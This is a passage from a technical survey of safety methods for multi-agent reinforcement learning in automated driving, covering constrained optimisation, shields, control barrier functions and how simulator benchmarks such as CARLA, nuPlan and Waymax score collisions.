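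### When no multiplier works

The Lagrangian method has theoretical support for a single agent because the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem, a property called strong duality. Alatur and colleagues prove that this property can fail with several agents, even when they all share one reward.

In an example merge, two cars share a reward of 3 if the ramp car goes first, 1 if the main-road car goes first, 0 if both wait and −10 if they crash. Whenever the ramp car goes, it causes a near miss or a crash, which counts as 1 toward the safety limit of 0.5 per merge.

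A traffic light could let each car go first half the time, for an average reward of 2 at a cost of exactly 0.5. Cars that choose independently cannot alternate like this. Their best average reward within the limit is 1.5, with the main-road car always waiting and the ramp car going half the time. No value of the multiplier λ leads them to this solution. If λ is below 2, the ramp car always goes first and causes twice as many near misses as the limit allows. If λ is above 2, the main-road car always goes first, for a reward of only 1. Similarly, in Alatur and colleagues' grid, one solution of the multiplier problem has the agents collide in every episode, although the limit is 0.1.

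Their alternative is for agents to take turns, starting from a feasible set of policies. In each round, every agent works out its best feasible policy while the others stay fixed, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. In a potential game, each switch raises the potential. It cannot rise forever, so the process ends near a Nash equilibrium, and every set of policies along the way respects the limits.

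*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the need for agents to take turns, but all agents must share a single cost function, so a car and a pedestrian could not have separate ones.

Both proofs assume a finite list of states and a policy that stores separate action probabilities for each one. A driving network receives continuous positions and speeds, and an update for one situation changes its behaviour in others. The guarantees also become very weak for long episodes. When the agents must respect the limits while exploring an unknown environment, Alatur and colleagues' bound on the experience needed grows with the tenth power of the number of steps per episode. For 25 seconds of driving at ten steps a second, that factor alone is about 10²⁴. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but their experiments had only six steps on the grid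 and two in a congestion game. Driving also may not be a potential game, because road users react to one another.

### Merging with constraints

*CARGO* (2026) is a method for cooperative driving that tries to identify which car is responsible for a danger. The table compares its constraint handling with two standard approaches in low-density traffic, with the rest of the system unchanged. PCPO first improves the reward, then moves the policy back towards those that satisfy the constraints.

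| Constraint method | Merged successfully | Crashed | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 30.3% | 22.7% | 24.0 |
| PCPO | 56.7% | 16.7% | 23.8 |
| *CARGO*'s own | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 |

*CARGO*'s cars were also slightly faster, so they did not avoid crashes by driving slowly. However, the baselines look weak. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, 47% of attempts ended in neither a merge nor a crash, and more than a fifth ended in a crash. Since the method is designed to limit collisions, it may have been badly tuned. *CARGO* itself still crashed in 2% of attempts, even though traffic was light and the cars cooperated.

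Gigaflow, which used ordinary collision penalties, collided in 0.43% of Waymax scenes. The tests differ too much to compare this rate directly with the results of the constrained methods here. But Gigaflow trained on far more driving than any of them, and the amount of training may matter more than how the algorithm handles the safety limit.

### Who pays for a collision

A collision involves at least two road users, and the designer has to decide which of them it counts against. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts every collision against both agents and gives each agent its own multiplier. The collision then counts as much against a car hit from behind as against the car that hit it.

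The other option is to set one limit for the whole group, but this can hide unequal risk. If ten road users share a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode, the average is at most 0.01 each, yet the same cyclist could be the victim in every collision.

A shared limit is also a poor guide to which agent should change its behaviour. In Zheng, Singh and Mangharam's example, three robots carry a package towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the others keep going. If all three receive equal blame, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL instead calculates how strongly each agent's action affected the violation and divides the cost in that proportion. If a car had three times as much influence as a cyclist, it would bear 75% of the cost. The total stays the same, and the multiplier still depends on the group's cost.

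With one obstacle, the robots delivered the package without touching the obstacle in 36% of episodes, compared with 7% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 9% for training without constraints. In a simulated road network where six districts controlled the traffic entering a centre, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as training without constraints, and MACPO completed 48% as many. The limit in this test was on congestion in the centre, so the result does not show how well either method prevents collisions.

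An agent can influence a crash without being at fault for it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. A driver who brakes hard and makes a crash less severe could therefore receive most of the blame, because the braking had a large influence on the outcome.

If the pedestrians are also learning, training can meet a shared safety limit by teaching them to wait, as Aryan and colleagues' pedestrians did, while the car drives as before. A limit on the car's own collisions, measured among pedestrians who never wait, would push training to change the car's driving instead.

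### Collisions during training

Most of these methods break their limits while they learn. The Lagrangian method usually raises its multiplier because the policy has already collided too often. MACPO can start from an unsafe policy, but its guarantee then does not hold from the start. Zheng and Gu's proof requires the cars to try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that cause crashes.

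Crashes during training harm nobody in a simulator, and early ones are useful experience. They would matter if a company wanted its cars to keep learning on public roads. Alatur and colleagues' method for safe exploration is meant for this kind of situation, but it needs a feasible policy to start from, and each agent must always be able to get its cost strictly below the limit while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The method also still defines safety as an average, so with a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, a car could crash on one trip in a hundred throughout its training and count as having explored safely.

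## Shields and safety filters

A limit on average cost allows some crashes by design. A shield instead checks each action just before the car carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and PlusAI's Guardrails do this with hand-written rules. Developers can also compute a shield from a definition of safety and a model of the surroundings.

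### Building a shield

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a safety specification and a coarse model of what can happen after each action. The specification is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the agents never collide". The model needs only the details that matter for safety, so the policy still has to learn everything else. A program then treats driving as a game between the agents and their surroundings, and looks for the states from which the agents can stay safe forever, whatever the surroundings do.

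In a very simple model, a car approaches a pedestrian standing in the road, and distance is measured in whole cells. The car's top speed is three cells per step. At each step, it changes its speed by at most one cell per step and then moves.

1. The program removes every state in which the car has reached the pedestrian.
2. It removes every state from which all actions lead to a removed state. At speed 2 and one cell away, the car reaches the pedestrian even if it brakes to speed 1, so that state goes.
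3. It repeats the search. At speed 3 and three cells away, braking leaves the car at speed 2 and one cell away, which the program has just removed. That state goes too.
4. Another search finds nothing more to remove. The car is safe at speed 1 from one cell away, at speed 2 from two cells and at speed 3 from four.

The shield allows only actions that keep the car within the remaining states. If the car is five cells away at speed 2, it may hold its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating would leave it two cells away at speed 3.

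During training, a shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a shield that replaces unsafe actions, both during and after training. It changes the actions of as few agents as possible and penalises the agents it overrules. In two tests where four agents had to reach their targets, training without a shield produced 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes. Training with shields produced none, although the agents earned less reward in the second test.

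### Why one shield for everyone is too expensive

A central shield has to cover every combination of the agents' states. If each car can be in 1,000 states, two cars have a million joint states and ten cars have 10³⁰. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents, even on small grid maps.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) had the same trouble in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* with a platoon of three cars, two of which the shield controlled. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 m to 50 m, the computation took 78 minutes.

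Factored shields divide the map into areas, and each shield handles only the agents in its own area. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) point out in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can hold up traffic. If a shield has no information about whether the next area will accept a departing agent, it has to treat that agent as staying put, so it also stops the agent behind. Their dynamic shields merge when agents come close to one another and split when they move apart. However, if all the agents gather in one place, as they usually do at a busy junction, the result is a central shield again. To keep the computation manageable, the shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, which does not rule out a trap just beyond that.

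In distributed shielding, each agent has its own shield, based only on what that agent observes. For the platoon with the 50 m limit, this reduced the computation time from 78 minutes to 3 seconds. With the full 200 m range, the computation took 6.5 seconds. Because the cars were alike, Brorholt and colleagues could use the same shield for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

While the agent is moving, online shields work out which actions to block, considering only states it could soon reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, use a model of how likely the other agents are to make each move. For every action available at the next decision, their program calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision over the next few steps, then blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. They tested the method on a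 two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the program can calculate while the snake travels down a corridor.

A car has no such corridors. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that the method has no upper limit on computing time and would probably not work if every state called for a decision. A car that chooses an action ten times a second comes close to needing a decision in every state.

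Handling other road users one at a time takes less computation. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a car in a car park creates one shield for each pedestrian it detects nearby and takes only actions that all the shields allow. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of pedestrians. But shields computed separately can conflict and leave the car with no allowed action, for example if one allows only braking and another allows only driving on.

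### Shields that depend on one another's promises

Distributed shields do not always exist. Brorholt and colleagues first required each car's shield to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and found that no shield could guarantee this for a car in the middle of the platoon, because the car behind might hit it. In their model, a crash stops both cars, and the middle car can then no longer keep clear of the car in front.

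The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that its car will never hit the second car. The second car's shield assumes this and guarantees that its own car will never hit the third. Each shield is sound only if the cars behind meet their guarantees. The cars do not need radios, because the guarantees are fixed when the program computes the shields. In tests with ten cars, the researchers observed no safety violations, and the trained cars kept their total following distance 63% below that of a random baseline.

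The shields' guarantees have to come in a fixed order because circular ones can fail. Suppose the ramp car's shield lets it merge, assuming the main-road car will yield, while the main-road car's shield lets it continue, assuming the ramp car will yield. The cars crash even though each shield is correct given its assumption.

Making no assumptions about other agents, however, can make a shield too restrictive. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with the same structure as the merge. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must always choose 0. In the merge, both cars would wait forever, but if the main-road car promises to yield, the ramp car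 can go.

Adalat and colleagues check a set of promises together, so agents can rely on each other without the circular error. Training then selects the set that earns the team the most reward from those that passed. In the merge, this means choosing a priority rule.

Matching shields work for a fleet because one developer can install them in every car. An automated car among people cannot ensure that the driver behind it or a pedestrian will behave in a particular way. Its designer can assume nothing about their behavior, but then the car will often have to wait. The alternative is to assume that they follow certain rules, in which case the safety guarantee no longer holds if they break those rules.

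### Control barrier functions

The shields above work with lists of states and actions, but steering and braking are continuous. A control barrier function describes safety with a number h, which is zero or more in safe states. A filter then allows only actions that satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

where λ, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining safety. If h starts at or above zero, it can never fall below zero. As Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, explain, such a filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at each step, which changes the policy's action as little as possible.

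Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m from a standing pedestrian. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, and the designer wants a margin of 2 m. A suitable barrier function is the distance minus the stopping distance and the margin:

h = 20 − 10 − 2 = 8 m

If h is 8 m and may fall by at most 20% in each 0.1-second step, it must be at least 6.4 m after the next step.

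- If the car holds its speed, it moves 1 m closer and h becomes 19 − 10 − 2 = 7.0 m. The filter allows this.
- If the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it moves 1.015 m closer and reaches 10.3 m/s, which raises its stopping distance to 10.61 m. Then h becomes 6.38 m, and the filter refuses. The closest acceleration it allows is about 2.9 m/s².
- If the car brakes fully, its distance to the pedestrian and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays at 8 m.

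Full braking never lowers h, so as long as h is not negative, the filter always has at least one action to allow.

A poorly chosen h loses this property. Suppose the designer leaves out the stopping distance, so that h is the distance minus the margin, or 18 m. The car can then hold 10 m/s until it is 6 m from the pedestrian, because each step until then reduces h by at most 20%. At 6 m, even full braking would break the condition, so the filter can't allow any action. If the car brakes fully anyway, it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

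Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) write in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that many existing filters for connected cars have this fault. Their own filter extends the idea of a stopping distance to many cars on curved roads. To test an action, it predicts what would happen if the car took that action now and every car then braked to a standstill along its lane. The smallest clearance at any point in this prediction is h. If all the cars can currently brake without touching, braking is always allowed, so the filter always has at least one action it can permit.

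Each car runs its own filter, using a single broadcast at each step of everyone's positions, speeds and routes. For each pair of cars, the filters split an allowance for how far the two may depart from their braking paths, giving the larger share to the car approaching the other. This too is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, since the two cars are guaranteed to stay apart only if both keep to their shares.

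### A roundabout with and without the filter

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on ten policies deliberately taken from early in training, when the policies still crashed often. The maps were of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, with 16 and 12 cars respectively. The table gives averages over 60 one-minute runs for each method. The one-step filter measures clearance as the new filter does but looks only one step ahead. Model predictive shielding either accepts the policy's action or replaces it with full braking.

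| Method | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| One-step filter | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| New filter | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Every collision with a one-step filter came after a step in which the filter rejected every available action. Traffic also flowed better with the new filter, but part of this gain came from preventing crashes, because a crashed car had to start again on a new route.

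The collision counts of zero are limited evidence of safety, because the simulated cars move exactly as the filter's model predicts, and in that case the researchers' theorem already rules out collisions. The test shows that the program works and is fast enough, at about 13 milliseconds per 100-millisecond step, but not how the filter would cope with real tyres or sensors. The filter requires a clearance of only 10 cm between cars, which a small error in position could use up.

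Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on the roundabout with filtered cars, after further training. There were no collisions over 115 km, and the median trip time fell from 12.0 seconds to 10.3, mostly because the cars entered the roundabout sooner. Human drivers went first half the time when the next circulating car was 3.9 seconds away, while the filtered cars did so when it was 1.4 seconds away.

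The filter does not account for right of way, so a car may enter whenever a collision remains avoidable. In one case, a circulating car had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. This was safe because the circulating car had the same filter and had received the entering car's route. A human driver with priority might not have braked. The researchers used only periods without pedestrians or cyclists, and left mixed traffic and vulnerable road users to future work.

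### Connected cars and a driver who runs a red light

*Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented by Zhang, Han and colleagues at a robotics conference in 2023, tests three to five connected cars in the CARLA simulator. The cars share sensor data while a car outside their network runs a red light or suddenly brakes hard. Each connected car chooses among changing lanes, keeping its speed, braking and three levels of throttle. A barrier-function check removes the unsafe options, and if no safe option is left, the car makes an emergency stop.

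The table gives the share of runs without a collision, with the average reward in brackets. The reward depends on speed.

| Hazard | No shield | Shield | Shield, no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs a red light | 20% (445) | 94% (587) | 44% (514) |
| Car brakes suddenly | 2% (185) | 90% (927) | not tested |
| Car brakes suddenly in dense traffic | 0% (109) | 78% (724) | 48% (566) |

The cars without a shield had also trained with a Lagrangian limit on how close they came to others, so the limit alone gave them little protection. These cars are a weak baseline, though, because training lasted only 200 episodes and they crashed even in tests without a hazard. The higher rewards with the shield also partly reflect the crashes it prevented.

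With the shield, 22% of the dense-traffic runs still had a collision, so barrier functions did not prevent every collision once another driver behaved dangerously. The drop from 94% to 44% without communication is just as important. The shield's rules were the same, but the cars could no longer detect the red-light runner until it came into view.

### One learning car among ordinary traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Honda researchers Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) studied the setting closest to public roads, with a single learning car. They trained it to turn at an intersection without signs, among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A shield predicts that each other car will hold its speed, and surrounds the prediction with a zone of uncertainty that grows over time. The learning car can wait or go at one of three accelerations, and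 the shield removes any acceleration that would take it into another car's zone. The car had no collisions in the 20,000 simulated turns it learned from, and the researchers then checked the policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

The guarantee they can prove is much weaker than this record. In their worked example, each nearby car has at most about a 0.9% chance of leaving its zone, so with ten cars nearby, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 9%. The true risk is probably far lower, because the bound has to hold for almost any distribution of errors. But the bound assumes that drivers follow a distribution the researchers have measured and that nobody behaves adversarially.

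### Where the guarantees end

A guarantee holds only to the extent that its model is accurate. In the barrier example, h is zero when the car is 12 m from the pedestrian, and full braking stops the car 2 m short. That calculation assumes the pedestrian stands still. If they walk towards the car at 1.5 m/s, it hits them after 1.6 seconds, while still moving at 2 m/s. The designer can include the pedestrian's movement in h, but has to assume a maximum speed for them. Allowing for someone who runs at 3 m/s adds 6 m to the distance the car must keep.

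When nobody can supply the shield's model in advance, Xiao and colleagues learn one from data, but their guarantee then holds only with high probability. A model learned from ordinary traffic is likely to be least accurate for rare behaviour, such as a child running after a ball, where the shield matters most.

Delay uses up the margin too. At 10 m/s, a car that starts to brake 0.3 seconds late travels an extra 3 m, more than the whole margin in the example. Xu and colleagues assume in their proofs that messages arrive without delay. The proofs also cover only the moments at which the controller runs, ten times a second. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m between those moments.

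A missed detection is worse because no fixed margin can cover it. The car-park system in *Towards Responsible AI* creates a shield for each pedestrian it detects, so a pedestrian it misses has no shield.

Sometimes there is no safe action. If a pedestrian steps out 9 m in front of the car in the example, h is −3 m and the car cannot stop in time. Zhang and colleagues' cars would make an emergency stop, and Könighofer and colleagues' online shield would still allow the least risky action. Other shields can fail to return an action. This sometimes happened in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), although its agents, which moved on a grid, had no collisions at any point in training. An agent on a grid can stay where it is when its shield fails, but a car at 10 m/s keeps moving. *Towards Responsible AI* also acknowledges cases in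 which its shield's behaviour is undefined.

### Policies that come to lean on the filter

A policy trained with a shield never encounters the crashes that its worst actions would have caused. In most of Könighofer and colleagues' experiments with Snake, policies trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one. This happened even when policies were penalised for blocked actions. The researchers conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

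Other work accepts that the policy will depend on its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, and proves that training with a filter need not lower the best performance a policy can reach. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy learns to work with its filter and must be deployed with the same one.

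This is reasonable as long as the filter works, but it weakens the argument that a car with a policy and a filter has two layers of protection, because both can fail together. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the filter does nothing, and a policy that has relied on the filter may have learned little caution.

Xu and colleagues had better results with a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. They trained their crash-prone policies further with the filter on, then tested them with it off. Collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7%. The results may differ from those in Snake because these policies had first trained without a filter and so had already experienced collisions.

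The barrier function can also be used as a reward during training, without a filter. Xu and Alrifaee proposed this in May 2026 for connected cars at an intersection, partly because filters become hard to compute when many cars interact. Their version looked one step ahead and outperformed a reward based on time-to-collision. In the November tests the advantage was small, with 0.71 collisions per km against 0.86. A reward based on braking to a standstill lowered the rate to 0.05, but it rose to 0.59 on a map the policies had not trained on.

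### The cost of braking too much

A filter that brakes whenever safety is uncertain can have a perfect collision record in a simulator where every other car reacts instantly, but human drivers take time to react. Suppose a driver follows 8 m behind an automated car, both travelling at 10 m/s, and takes one second to react. If the automated car brakes fully, the driver travels 10 m before braking and hits it, even with equally good brakes. Hard braking can also injure passengers. Unnecessary braking therefore reduces safety as well as comfort, and a collision count that leaves it out favours filters that brake too readily.

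By this standard, the two methods with no collisions in Aachen differ widely. Model predictive shielding switched a car to full braking in about one step out of 15. The new filter did so in one step out of 300, or a tenth of a second in every 30 seconds of driving. After the further training, this fell to a tenth of a second in about seven minutes. The ride was still rough, with about four times the jerk of the human drivers, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

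A car can also make others brake. Isele and colleagues gave their car 1 point for completing its turn and took away 0.1 for every time step in which another car was braking. Each step lasted 0.2 seconds, so making one driver brake for two seconds cancelled that point. A similar penalty would have given the cars at the Aachen roundabout a reason to let the circulating car go first.

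## What simulator benchmarks measure

A collision rate depends on the benchmark as well as the policy, because each benchmark has its own scenes, simulated traffic and rules about which collisions count. Gigaflow's results come from three benchmarks that differ in all of these.

| | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | 1 to 3 km, several minutes | About 14 seconds, under 100 m | 8 seconds, under 100 m |
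| Source of scenes | Hazards designed by hand | Recorded driving in four cities | Recorded driving in US cities |
| Other cars | Rule-based, able to change lanes | Log replay, or Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) along the lane centre | Log replay, or IDM along the recorded path |
| Collisions that count | All | At-fault only | Any overlap between two outlines |
| Cost of running a red light | About 29 points out of 100 | None | None |

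CARLA's designers based its hazards on a list of typical pre-crash situations from the US road-safety agency NHTSA. CARLA's newer routes are 7 to 10 km long. nuPlan draws on 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, which its developers sorted by computer into 73 types of scene (*Towards learning-based planning*). The simulator in *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) uses nine-second excerpts from Waymo's recordings. The first second provides context, and the policy drives for the remaining eight.

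### One red light, three scores

Suppose a car reaches a junction just after the light turns red, with no cross traffic. It can brake hard or drive on.

In CARLA, driving on is expensive. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by

1 / (1 + Σ c · n)

where n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is their weight. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. On an otherwise perfect route, one red light gives a score of 71, one collision with a vehicle 59 and one with a pedestrian 50. Running four stop signs therefore costs as much as hitting a pedestrian. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic for a quarter of the route can cost as much as running a red light.

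In nuPlan, a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives too far against the traffic or makes too little progress. A car that causes a collision with a pedestrian therefore gets the same score as one that barely moves. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of time-to-collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). Braking beyond the comfort limits lowers the score by 12.5 points out of 100, while running a red light has no direct penalty.

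Adding a red-light penalty to nuPlan would be difficult because its developers inferred the state of the lights from the traffic. They labelled a light green if cars were moving through the junction. On about 1,000 frames that they checked by hand, the labels were right 68.7% of the time, and the moment when a light changed was especially hard to infer. A penalty based on these labels would often punish a car for obeying the real light.

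Waymax checks for collisions, leaving the road or route, and physically impossible movements. It also measures progress and how far the car strays from the recorded path. None of these metrics directly penalises running a red light. CARLA penalised the Tartu policy for going round red lights through the oncoming lane, but Waymax would do so only if the car hit something.

A scoring formula can also reward odd strategies, such as abandoning a route early. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.6. A car that hit one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route would score 0.6 points for finishing, but 7.2 for giving up after 2 km. Teams noticed this, and CARLA's organisers replaced the multipliers with the current formula in March 2025. The same car now scores 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for giving up. The drawback is that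 later collisions lower the score very little, with the tenth on this route removing only 1.2 points.

### Gigaflow's collisions, sorted by cause

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision that Gigaflow's policy had in Waymax and nuPlan, and judged what had caused it.

| Cause | Waymax | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Scene started in collision, or sensor noise put a road user inside the car | 78 (41.7%) | 9 |
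| Behaviour of the simulated traffic | 104 (55.6%) | 6 |
| Gigaflow's policy | 5 (2.7%) | 0 |
| Total | 187 in 44,097 scenes | 15 in 1,118 scenes |

In Waymax, the collisions attributed to the traffic included some in which cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) swerved into the ego vehicle. These cars follow their recorded paths and adjust only their speed, so they may swerve for a reason that no longer exists, or into a space that the ego vehicle had left free in the recording. In nuPlan, four of the six collisions attributed to the traffic involved replayed pedestrians who walked into the ego vehicle while it was stopped or trying to avoid them. The other two involved road users that ran a red light.

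In CARLA, the researchers attribute 69% of the policy's infractions to three causes outside its control. Gridlock in the simulated traffic caused 33%, pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to anyone caused 20%, and imprecise checks for red lights and stop signs caused 16%.

This sorting shows that Waymax can no longer distinguish well between good policies. A policy that made half as many errors of its own as Gigaflow would have a total of about 185, compared with Gigaflow's 187. The recorded human drivers "collide" in 0.61% of scenes, and Gigaflow in 0.43%. Fu and colleagues attribute the human figure to noise in the recorded positions and outlines, so the comparison does not show that Gigaflow is safer than people. They treat the human figure as a lower bound on the collision rate, but Gigaflow's result shows that a policy can avoid some of these false collisions.

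The researchers judged their own system, although they published videos of the infractions so that others can check. They also used a narrow standard, counting a Waymax collision against the policy only if it was at fault and could have avoided the crash. A careful human driver often avoids crashes that would have been someone else's fault, and a policy that fails to do so is less safe even if it isn't at fault.

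nuPlan's automatic fault rule gives a very different result. It blames the ego vehicle for hitting something stationary or in front of it, or for hitting a neighbour while changing lanes. It excuses the ego vehicle when another car hits it from behind or when it has stopped. Gigaflow scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which is equivalent to failing about 18 of the 1,118 scenes. The researchers found the policy at fault in none. They may well be right about cases such as a pedestrian who appears inside the car, which a simple rule cannot recognise. But a reader who sees only one of the two figures would get a misleading impression of how settled the question of fault is.

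The researchers examined only the scenes that ended in a collision, so they missed the simulated traffic's errors in the policy's favour. For example, an IDM car may brake instantly for a vehicle that cuts in too close. A human driver might have hit that vehicle, but the benchmark records no collision. Removing the collisions that the traffic model caused, without adding those it prevented, makes any policy look safer than it is.

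### Replayed and reactive traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) argues that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never change course, while IDM cars are too accommodating.

Log replay can unfairly penalize cautious driving because the replayed vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the recorded car drove at 10 m/s and another car followed 15 m behind at the same speed. If the ego vehicle replaces the recorded car and drives at 8 m/s, the replayed car behind closes the gap at 2 m/s and hits it after 7.5 seconds. Waymax counts this as a collision, whereas nuPlan doesn't penalize the ego vehicle for it.

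Replaying recorded traffic can make an assertive ego vehicle score worse or better than it should. If it pulls out in front of a driver who would have slowed slightly in reality, the replayed driver hits it. But a driver who made room in the recording does so again however aggressively the ego vehicle cuts in, and a pedestrian who waited still waits however fast it approaches.

Reactive traffic fixes some of these problems but gives the policy something new to exploit. Fu and colleagues used a deep Q-network to train policies in each kind of traffic, then tested every policy in both. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision.

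| Trained in | Tested in IDM traffic | Tested in log replay |
|---|---|---|
| IDM traffic | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Log replay | 4.9% | 8.7% |

Both policies collided more often in log replay than in IDM traffic, but the rate nearly quadrupled for the policy trained among IDM cars and less than doubled for the other. Fu and colleagues think the first policy had learned to rely on IDM cars to stop for it. It did worse than the other policy even in IDM traffic, so training among accommodating drivers brought no advantage in this experiment. Both policies were simple baselines that their designers expected others to improve on, so the size of the effect may be different for stronger policies.

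Some planners score lower in reactive traffic than in replayed traffic. In *CaRL* (2025), a planner that imitates human driving scored 90 in nuPlan's replayed traffic but 83 among reactive cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while a rule-based planner scored above 92 in both. The imitation planner had learned from recordings and had trouble adapting to IDM cars. The rule-based planner is an extension of IDM, and nuPlan's developers warn that a planner built on the same assumptions as the simulated traffic may have an unfair advantage. Rankings can therefore partly reflect how similar each planner's driving is to that of the simulated cars.

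IDM also needs modification to handle merging, because its formula accounts only for the vehicle ahead. nuPlan's developers suggest extending each vehicle's outline in proportion to its speed, so that an IDM car responds to merging traffic sooner. They left pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths because both are often uncooperative and hard to model. nuPlan's "reactive" score therefore does not measure how the car and these road users adjust to each other.

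Traffic models that learn from recordings, such as the one in *nuPlan-R*, are a third option. Simulated drivers trained this way can brake late or hesitate as people do, but they also cause collisions that no human would. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in all three kinds of traffic. A result that holds in all three is more convincing than a higher score in any one, since the three models make different errors.

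### How realism is scored

Simulated road users can themselves be tested for realism. The usual test is the Waymo challenge that Montali and colleagues introduced.

1. The simulator receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and the map.
2. It simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
3. For each of nine features, the scoring program calculates how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the 32 simulations.
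4. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists four features that describe movement (linear and angular speed and acceleration), three that describe interaction (collisions, time-to-collision and distance to the nearest object) and two that describe position relative to the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions get extra weight. Roughly, if a cyclist slowed down in the recording, the simulator gets partial credit if the cyclist slows down in half of the simulations, and almost none if the cyclist never does.

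The scale is hard to interpret. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report scores of 0.16 for random movement, 0.62 for Gigaflow, 0.66 for the best system in their comparison and only 0.72 for the recorded behaviour itself. A simulation in which nobody moves scores 0.50, partly because stationary road users rarely collide or leave the road. Gigaflow also gained about 0.02 when the researchers added small random errors to every position to imitate the sensor noise in the recordings, which made the simulation more like the data but did not make the driving more human.

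Scores from different years may not be comparable. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports a winning score of 0.517 in the first challenge, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list 0.645 for the same system, presumably because the scoring had changed. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules, so its apparent lead over Gigaflow may not be real.

A model that collides more can also score higher. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the collision-prone imitation model scored 0.755, while self-play with some human data scored 0.725. A realistic simulator should include some bad driving, so this is a problem only if someone treats the score as evidence that a policy is safe to deploy.

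The challenge requires simulated pedestrians and cyclists, but its headline score combines them with the cars, so realistic cars can offset unrealistic pedestrians. Gigaflow's entry used its learned policy for cyclists but not for pedestrians. The pedestrians followed a hand-written rule, walking at their initial speed and direction and stopping if they were about to collide with a vehicle within half a second. Gigaflow's score of 0.62 is therefore not evidence that self-play produces realistic pedestrians.

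The data on pedestrians are also poor. In the recordings, 30% of pedestrians count as colliding, compared with 5% of cyclists and less than 1% of vehicles. When nobody in the simulation moves, the figure for pedestrians is still 20%, so most of these "collisions" must exist from the start. Many are probably people walking side by side whose outlines overlap. As in SPACeR's tests, simulators lose points for avoiding these false collisions.

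### What a comparable safety report should state

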